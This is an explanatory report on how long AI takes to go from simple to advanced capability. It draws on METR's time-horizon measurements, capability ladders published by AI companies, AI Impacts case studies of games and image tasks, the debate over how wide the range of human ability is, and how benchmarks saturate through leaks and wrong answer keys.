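# How long AI takes to move from simple to advanced capability

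## What does it mean for AI to go from simple to advanced capability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually manage the easy tasks in a field before the hard ones. Chess programs beat beginners before they beat champions, and AI that writes software fixed small bugs before it built whole applications. The transition time is the calendar time from when AI first meets a stated simple threshold to when it first meets a stated advanced one. It is roughly how much warning people get if their work or safety depends on the advanced version of a task.

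### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. The best known are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. An agent is a model that can take many steps on its own towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

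Much of the evidence about AI progress concerns exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that the length of software task AI can finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a task length of one hour would grow to two hours after seven months, four hours after fourteen months, and about 1,000 hours after ten doublings, or just under six years. Charts of such growth normally use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

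Kwa and colleagues, working at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would capture the true value about 95% of the time. They calculated the interval by redrawing their sample of tasks and attempts 10,000 times, so it accounts for chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled, but not for uncertainty about whether software tasks were the right ones to sample. The median is the middle value of a set. A forecaster's median date for an event is the date by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened.

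### Four choices behind every transition time

Let t(x, q) be the first date on which some AI completes tasks of level x, in a given field, with a success rate of at least q. Then

transition time = t(advanced, q) − t(simple, q).

Anyone measuring how long AI takes to go from simple to advanced capability has to choose the field, the simple threshold, the advanced threshold and the success rate. An estimate of two to three years, such as trend extrapolations yield, means little without all four.

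In programming, the simple threshold could be a one-line bug fix and the advanced one a month-long project. Both descriptions leave a lot unspecified. The tasks on which Kwa and colleagues compared people with AI give a sense of what lies between them.

| Human working time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
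| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run far faster, using custom graphics-chip code |

A month of work, counted as 167 hours, is about 1,100 times as long as the nine-minute bug fix but only about 180 times as long as the 56-minute script. Measuring from the script therefore gives a shorter transition time for the same AI.

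"Month-long project" also needs a careful definition. In its notes on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. In a real month-long project, later work depends on earlier work, as when each repair to a complicated system exposes the next fault. "Delivering" the project could mean passing a set of automatic checks or satisfying a client who keeps changing the brief, which is presumably much harder.

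How long a task takes depends on who does it, so a threshold such as a month of human work has to specify the kind of person doing the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's figures describe a skilled person with little or no prior knowledge of the project.

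The choice of success rate affects the measured transition time most when the start and end use different rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks AI models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time. The two lengths grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days, so using either rate at both the start and the end gives much the same transition time. But if the transition runs from when AI fixes the bug 50% of the time to when it delivers the project 80% of the time, the four- to sixfold difference adds 2 to 2.6 doublings, or roughly 14 to 18 months. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to date the start from a striking demonstration and the end from when they can rely on the AI.

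AI's performance at programming doesn't represent its performance in other fields. METR expects the length of task that AI can handle to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

Outsiders usually date a capability by the public announcement of the first model that has it, though the developer had the model earlier. If that delay stays constant, it shifts the start and end dates equally and doesn't affect the measured transition time. But if developers start holding their best models back for longer, the measured time will exceed the true one.

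### Three ways to fix the thresholds

The oldest method comes from games and uses the grades that people already give one another. Players of the board game Go start at around 30 kyu and climb through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that, by these grades, computers needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. Such grades are useful because competition between people settled what they mean before any AI came along. Most fields have nothing so exact. "Junior" and "senior" programmer, for example, are job titles, not grades earned in competition. Even in Go the steps are uneven, since the top ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones.

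Another method is to define simple and advanced capability as two scores on a fixed test, say 10% and 90%. This is convenient and the data are plentiful, but a test only separates models in its middle range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a very good model and an even better one both score 100%. The two scores also cover only the range of difficulty in the test. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming benchmark, consists of 500 real software issues checked by professional developers. By Epoch AI's account, the developers rated 39% of them as fixes of under 15 minutes, 52% as taking 15 minutes to an hour, and only three issues as taking more than four hours. A model could therefore go from 10% to 90% on this test without completing a task that would take a developer a full day.

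Epoch AI avoids part of the problem by statistically combining about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale, the basis of its Epoch Capabilities Index. But a point on the scale has no everyday meaning, so few people could say what an AI gains by moving up five points.

Capability is easier to picture when measured in human working time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed grading AI by the time limit at which it still beats people. His "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. His example tasks include recognising objects in images and answering trivia for a one-second AGI, sitting exams and diagnosing patients for a one-hour AGI, and founding a startup and writing a new operating system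 for a one-month AGI. METR's time horizon applies a similar idea to software. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

The weakness of measuring capability by task length is that two tasks of equal length can differ enormously in difficulty for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of laser sensor. Each might take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought language models could not do the design work at all. Ngo accepted that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than one would otherwise guess.

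There is now statistical evidence that the scale is uneven even within software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps and look the same on a logarithmic chart. Other things being equal, someone who expected the second step to take as long as the first would be too optimistic. Human working time still seems the best of the three measures for questions about jobs and projects, as long as readers don't treat equal multiples as equal amounts of progress.

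### Two published ladders

Companies have also published general scales of AI capability. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, November 2023), from Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposes one that ranks systems against people. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as half of skilled adults (the 50th percentile). "Expert" means at least the 90th percentile, and the next level, first called "Virtuoso" and later renamed "Exceptional", means at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can rank high as a narrow system while a chatbot that handles many kinds of tasks ranks low as a general one. The researchers rated the ChatGPT of 2023 competent at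 short essays and simple code, but only "Emerging" overall.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed its staff a different scale in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five stages as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The last stage is AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Executives told staff that the company was at the first stage and "on the cusp" of the second.

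Neither scale gives the time between levels. Morris and colleagues were classifying systems, and they warned that progress between levels might be nonlinear, with the ability to learn new skills a likely cause of acceleration. They proposed no benchmark and declined to specify what share of tasks a system must pass to earn a general level. Without these, there is no way to date when a system reaches a level, or to calculate the time between levels. OpenAI's stages are vaguer still, since each names a kind of work and none comes with a test. Axios remarked at the time that "reasoning" could prove as hard to specify as AGI itself. The only duration in OpenAI's scheme is how long a stage-three agent would work on a user's behalf, which Quartz reported as "several days".

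Google DeepMind's more recent *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurable standard. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes testing AI and a large sample of people on the same unpublished tasks, then reporting what share of the people the AI beats on each faculty. In principle, such results could be used to time how long AI takes to move from the human median to the 99th percentile. However, the sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, while the 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. For translation or surgery, these standards are so different that AI would reach the "median human" threshold on very different dates.

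### Transition time and the arrival of human-level AI

Public argument about AI mostly concerns the year in which human-level AI will arrive. The *AI Timelines* page on the forum LessWrong distinguishes such questions from "takeoff speed", its term for how fast AI develops after that point. The transition time from simple to advanced capability is a more general measure, because it can start and end at any level of capability. Tobias Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, argues that human level is a poor starting point because AI's strengths are so uneven that by the time it matches people at everything, it will far surpass them at most things. Baumann prefers to measure how long AI's share of the world economy takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Tom Davidson, in work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the time between AI that can readily perform 20% of tasks and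 AI that can perform all of them.

Two forecasters can agree on the interval and disagree on the date. Both might expect AI to go from hour-long to month-long programming projects in three years. One thinks other intellectual work will follow at once and expects human-level AI soon afterwards, while the other thinks that judgement and dealing with people will delay human-level AI for decades. Forecasters can also agree on the date and disagree on the interval, if one expects steady progress until then and the other expects little progress for a long time and then rapid progress at the end. Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, disagreed about the pattern of progress in the comments under Ngo's post. Ngo guessed that the length of task AI can handle would grow tenfold every year and a half. Kokotajlo expected slow growth at first and then acceleration, which would make the later steps much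 shorter than the early ones.

We cannot measure how long AI takes to reach an advanced capability without defining that capability, and loose definitions make arrival dates unreliable. For example, at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) treats the episode as marketing.

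More careful forecasters define their milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply a fair chance that the milestones will be less than a year apart. A precise interval is harder to derive because the gap between two median dates need not equal the median gap.

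The definition of advanced capability can also change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Faster measured progress explained part of the shift, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the length of task that the system must complete with 80% success, from three years of human work to one. If task length doubles steadily every four months, as Kokotajlo then assumed, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

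## How long did earlier AI take to go from beginner to expert?

The longest records of AI moving from simple to advanced capability come from games. Programmers have written chess and draughts programs since the 1950s. In October 2020, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published most of a set of case studies on how long machines took to cross the human range, from beginner to the best expert.

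| Field | Starting level and date | Final level and date | Transition time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, between 1956 and 1961 | Roughly equal to the world champion, 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Someone who has just learned the game, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
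| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | 20 years |

The board games took more than thirty years each, while image classification took three years. Progress was faster in some fields than in others, but part of the gap comes from where the researchers set the thresholds.

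### Dating the crossing in chess

Chess has the best records of the six. Players hold Elo ratings, which depend on their results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other:

expected score of A ÷ expected score of B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, counting a win as one and a draw as half. A beginner is rated around 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014.

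AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, the year of the Bernstein program, an early complete chess program. The program's rating of about 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. Another diagram, from 2002 and also unsourced, shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. The measured period ends in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, higher than any human rating before or since.

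AI Impacts ends the crossing in 2006. Many people would have ended it in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but AI Impacts didn't because winning one match doesn't show that a machine is the stronger player overall. The crossing took 40 years if it ended in 1997, and 56 years if it ran from 1950 to 2006. "About 50 years" is a fair summary, but the exact figure of 49 depends too much on the choice of dates to be reliable.

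The second half of the period is much better documented than the first. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) begins in 1985, and even for those years its compilers copied most of the figures by hand from a video. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady improvement in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equaled only about four years of ordinary progress.

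Over the whole 49 years, the best program gained about 43 points a year. Faster computers supplied some of this gain, but Constantin (2017) pointed out in *Performance trends in AI* that, in Go, exponential growth in hardware produces only roughly linear growth in Elo. Katja Grace, the main author of the chess study, put the gain for chess programs at 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. At that rate, the 2,100 points between the Bernstein program and Rybka would have taken 35 to 70 doublings if nobody had improved the software.

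Programmers could in principle have improved chess software sooner than they did. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a far more recent program, still played at a rating of about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 desktop machine. Its author estimated that a desktop processor available in 1994 would have been enough to match Kasparov. So ordinary computers were fast enough for superhuman chess for about twelve years before 2006 and lacked only the right program.

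### Weaker dates in the other fields

Few people kept careful records of bad programs, so the start dates are mostly less reliable than the end dates. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments and had no ratings. The claim that they had passed beginners by 1987 rests on informed guesses, including some by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the start date falls between 1968 and 1987. The end date is firmer. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version. Go programs therefore took between 30 and 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the top-ranked player.

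AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) infers beginner-level play from a television demonstration in 1956, after which IBM's share price rose by fifteen points. This is weak evidence of skill, but by 1962 a program by the same programmer had beaten a man who later became Connecticut state champion. The end date is also questionable, because the program Chinook took the world title in 1994 without beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of pancreatic cancer after six drawn games.

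The StarCraft figure combines dates from two different games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) takes its start date from private conversations with people who write programs for the original 1998 game. Its end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. Some people were still better than AlphaStar almost a year later, when it could beat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

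In image classification, the dates are well established, but the human levels are uncertain because they come from so few people. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and an answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five people, the researchers and some friends, got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A program called AlexNet passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%, which was still below the best of the five. The "trained" level was the score of a single annotator, who got 94.9% right after practising on a few hundred images. A program beat that in 2015 with 95.5%.

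The three-year figure covers a much narrower range of human skill than the chess figure, because a few hundred practice images is far less training than a world chess champion's decades. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance and defines "beginner" as about twice that rate and "superhuman" as half of it. By those definitions, AI went from beginner to superhuman in four years, from 2013 to 2017. The paper also gives a figure of 18 years for limit poker, in which the rules cap the size of bets, from an above-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015.

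The retinopathy study needs the most care. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* uses the average eye specialist as its standard, with 82% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases caught) and 95% specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared). The first algorithm, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it already caught more disease than the specialists but raised over three times as many false alarms. In late 2016, a Google algorithm with 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity performed on a par with eight specialists. Johnson gives the interval as "about ten years", but these dates are twenty years apart.

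The 1996 algorithm began so close to expert level that those twenty years can't be used to measure how long AI took to go from beginner to expert, but they are evidence that the last part of a transition can be slow. Whether a system counts as expert also depends on which images are included. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a trial in Thailand in which a system matched retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images as too poor to use.

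### Is the human range narrow or wide?

These studies bear on an older argument about how quickly AI would pass through human levels of ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, set out one side of it in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond our own. Their brains, in his account, have the same parts and differ by minor genetic adjustments at most, while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from either. He thought people tend to place the two humans at opposite ends of the scale only because we never deal with any other kind of mind.

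The essay gives no timetable, but many readers inferred that if the distance is tiny, AI should cover it almost at once. People would then get hardly any warning between a machine as capable as an ordinary person and one as capable as Einstein.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, disputes the inference that AI will move quickly through the range of human ability because human brains are similar. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely crawl because a part is broken. Fixing one might take an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already done. Someone building a first car from scratch could match the crawling ones and still be two centuries of engineering away from the fast ones. Similarly, a less able human brain may be a slightly damaged copy of a very sophisticated design, while an AI that performs equally well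 may have none of that design in it. Harmful mutations would produce a range of human ability however hard it was to build a better mind.

I find nothing in the brain comparison that survives this objection, but it doesn't prove that progress will be slow either. -

Evidence from cases where AI actually crossed the range of human skill matters more. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the human range. The fast cases that Grace knew of were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that most of the well-documented cases are board games and that other fields may differ.

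Yudkowsky wrote in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. People still disagree about whether language models are a fair test of his original claim, since the models contain far more knowledge than any person and are weak in ways that people are not.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to reconcile the two positions in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. One possibility is that human brains evolved for other things and are badly suited to chess, so a poor player uses a tiny part of the brain's power on the game and a master uses much more. Chess would then make the human range look wider than it is. But brains are very good at the seeing and moving that driving relies on, and self-driving cars still seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

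Another possibility is that AI is never really at "human level". A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes but handle ice terribly, so its average performance falls within the range of human drivers. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the averages fell within the human range so often.

Alexander thought the explanation that best fitted the data was that the range of human intelligence is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Yudkowsky would be right that even the least able human is far above a chimpanzee, and Grace would be right that most of the distance from zero to Einstein lies within the human range. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would, at the same pace, need another 45 to reach Einstein. Alexander also found this worrying, because evolution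 made humans so much cleverer than chimpanzees in a short time, which suggests that intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

Another, simpler objection to the long figures is that they mostly measure practice. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* separates the ability to learn from the competence a person already has. Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since the age of five, so the gap between him and a casual player is weak evidence of how differently their brains work. Among people who have all trained hard, the range of ability is much smaller.

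Counting only trained people would shorten the transition. If an ordinary person could reach a rating of, say, 2,000 after years of practice, the remaining 900 points to Rybka's level would take about 21 years at the average pace of chess progress, instead of 49 years for the full range. The narrower range is better for questions about skilled work, where even the weakest employees have had training, but the full range still matters for questions about how much warning the public gets.

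### How far the cases apply to general models

AI Impacts never had a representative sample. Its index of these studies was still a stub when last edited in October 2022, and it lists only a handful of fields. Choosing fields in which AI has already reached the top of the human range also leaves out those in which it is still progressing, which makes the typical time to cross that range look shorter than it is. But general models differ from the older programs in ways that could make them improve much faster.

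Each of the old programs did only one task. Grace saw no clear reason for a general method to progress faster than a narrow one, but suggested a way it might. By a very rough calculation from the link between brain size and intelligence, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points at chess, compared with the 30 to 60 that a chess program gains from doubling its hardware. An AI that gained about 300 points per doubling would cover the 2,100 points in seven doublings rather than 35 to 70.

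Money also came slowly to the older fields. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played a match using 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) discusses an OpenAI estimate that the computation in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling every 3.5 months. If chess hardware had grown at that rate, 35 to 70 doublings would have taken 10 to 20 years, even without better software. But nobody can sustain such growth for long, and companies that already spend heavily have less room for a sudden increase like the one in Go.

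Go also shows how a change of method can speed up progress. Earlier programs relied mainly on searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo combined search with two neural networks, one that picked out promising moves and one that judged who was winning, so it spent less time on hopeless lines of play. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional in an even game. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. AlphaGo went from the bottom to the top of the professional range in 19 months, after programs had spent about three decades below it.

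*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the first of these wins a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage was more cautious because DeepMind had put far more hardware and effort into the problem than anyone before. The new method and the extra resources came at the same time, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed.

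StarCraft followed a similar course. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* dates the announcement of DeepMind's StarCraft II project to November 2016, only about two years before the win over a professional. In image classification, the breakthrough was AlexNet, a deep neural network that beat the older techniques and passed untrained people in the same year. The three years to trained human level are counted from that breakthrough, whereas the figures for Go and StarCraft include the long wait for a new method.

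General models have so far looked more like the ImageNet case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that on some recent tests they went from poor results to beating human experts within a short time. Mukunda (2026) observes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that in mathematics, three years passed between OpenAI calling its models good at grade-school problems and its models solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. If current methods can take AI to the advanced threshold in a field, the transition would therefore more plausibly take a few years than several decades. If they can't, the transition also includes the time it takes to find a better method, which was most of the total in Go.

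## How long do today's tests last before AI masters them?

Most of the evidence on how fast general models improve comes from benchmarks. On the well-known ones, AI has usually gone from failing most of the questions to answering nearly all of them correctly in one to three years.

Five benchmarks come up often in announcements of new models. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. GPQA consists of science questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for other scientists, even those with a search engine. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software issues described earlier. Humanity's Last Exam, from early 2025, covers a similar range of subjects to MMLU but is much harder. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours, though the hardest take days.

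| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9%, September 2020 | 86.4%, March 2023 | 30 months |
| MMLU | 43.9%, September 2020 | 90.2%, April 2025 | 55 months |
| GPQA | 39%, November 2023 | 92% (on its "Diamond" subset), November 2025 | 24 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33%, August 2024 | 81%, November 2025 | 15 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4%, early 2025 | 44.7%, April 2026 | A little over a year |
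| FrontierMath | Under 2%, November 2024 | 94%, September 2026 | 22 months |

Lee (2026) gives the scores for MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The later scores for GPQA and SWE-bench Verified are from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath much sooner than most forecasters had expected.

The intervals are not directly comparable because the tests started at such different scores. Scores on FrontierMath rose across almost the whole scale in 22 months. MMLU scores started at 43.9%, though random guessing gets 25% because each question has four choices. SWE-bench Verified scores started at a third, and passing that test doesn't necessarily mean the code is good enough to use.

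MMLU has the longest history of the five tests. The best score doubled between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, then rose by less than four points over the next two years. Since 2024, every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that Lee thinks chance could explain the differences. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

### When a test stops separating models

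In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. High scores alone are not enough, because two models at 90% and 96% may still be clearly different. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model could raise the scores again.

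To measure this, they take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and compare it with the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, SE:

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On a test of 10,000 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 88% give an index of 0.82. If the fifth-best model scores 80%, the index drops to 0.02.

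Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. That share is less reliable than it looks. To stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results, they calculated SE using the square root of each test's number of questions, so a test of 10,000 counts as having 100. This makes chance look larger and tests look more saturated. When they used the real numbers, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The formula also doesn't require high top scores, so scores on some of the 29 may have stagnated before getting high.

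A benchmark's age had only a weak relation to whether it was saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. The way the sample was chosen may partly explain this. Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with reasonably current published scores, and companies tend to stop publishing scores on a test once models generally do well on it. Old tests that saturated quickly would therefore be missing.

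Larger tests lasted longer, since more questions make it possible to detect smaller differences between models. Tests assembled by experts also seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Several supposed safeguards made no measurable difference, including asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice and keeping the questions private. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether privacy helps.

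Tests designed by experts have not lasted very long either. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, among the expert-made benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. It also reported 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test.

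### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A test will saturate too early if its questions leak, because a model trained on the questions and answers may score well more from memory than from skill. Developers can also improve a model's performance on a particular style of question without seeing the real ones, which may be why keeping questions private did so little to delay saturation in the ICML study. Most FrontierMath problems are private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

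Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest honest score at around 93%. GPT-4's score of 86.4% was about 93% of that maximum. By that standard, MMLU was nearly mastered after 30 months, and the slow climb to 90% is weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

FrontierMath had many more errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Before then, a model could have lost marks for right answers, so part of the rise in scores may come from the fixes. The second version has 338 problems, including 43 in an especially difficult group called Tier 4.

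SWE-bench Verified had both faults. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. The leaks raised scores and the bad checks lowered them. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the 15 months in the table may be too short or too long.

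### Tests aimed just ahead of the models

Even a flawless benchmark would be a poor measure of how long AI takes to advance, because its designers decide roughly how long the test will last. They want current models to mostly fail it, since otherwise it couldn't measure further progress. They also don't want every model to score zero for ten years, since the test couldn't rank them. So they aim somewhat beyond the best models of the day. If AI improves at a steady pace, a test pitched five years ahead of current models lasts about five years. Most tests that become famous are pitched a few years ahead or less.

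The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because its organisers tried candidate questions on leading models and threw out those that the models answered correctly. This filtering also exaggerates the first gains. Suppose a model gets each question in some pool right half the time, and the designers ask each question once and keep only the ones it missed. Its original answers would score 0% on the finished test, but a second attempt would score about 50% even if the model had not improved.

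For the same reason, the early date in the table is when someone published the test, not when AI first met a simple threshold. AI's mathematical ability didn't change in any special way in November 2024, when FrontierMath appeared, and a researcher who had published the same problems in 2020 would have recorded a much longer interval.

Shorter test lifespans don't prove that AI is progressing faster, since designers may have become less ambitious or had less room to make tests harder than what models could already do. One remedy is to measure progress on a combined scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another is to follow one field through a series of tests whose order of difficulty people had agreed on before AI came along.

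### Mathematics: from school problems to open ones

Mathematics has such an order. Children's word problems are easier than competition problems, which are usually easier than research.

When OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, in October 2021, its best system solved about 55% of them. GPT-4 solved 92% in March 2023, 17 months later. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest well-known math contest for school pupils. That score was enough for a gold medal.

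| Step | Date | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 92% on GSM8K | March 2023 | – |
| 95% on MATH | September 2024 | 18 |
| Gold-medal score at the Olympiad | July 2025 | 10 |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 10 |
| 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 4 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with AI | November 2026 | 2 |

The unit distance conjecture is about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. The Riemann hypothesis, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The full progression took 44 months, or 61 counting from the publication of GSM8K.

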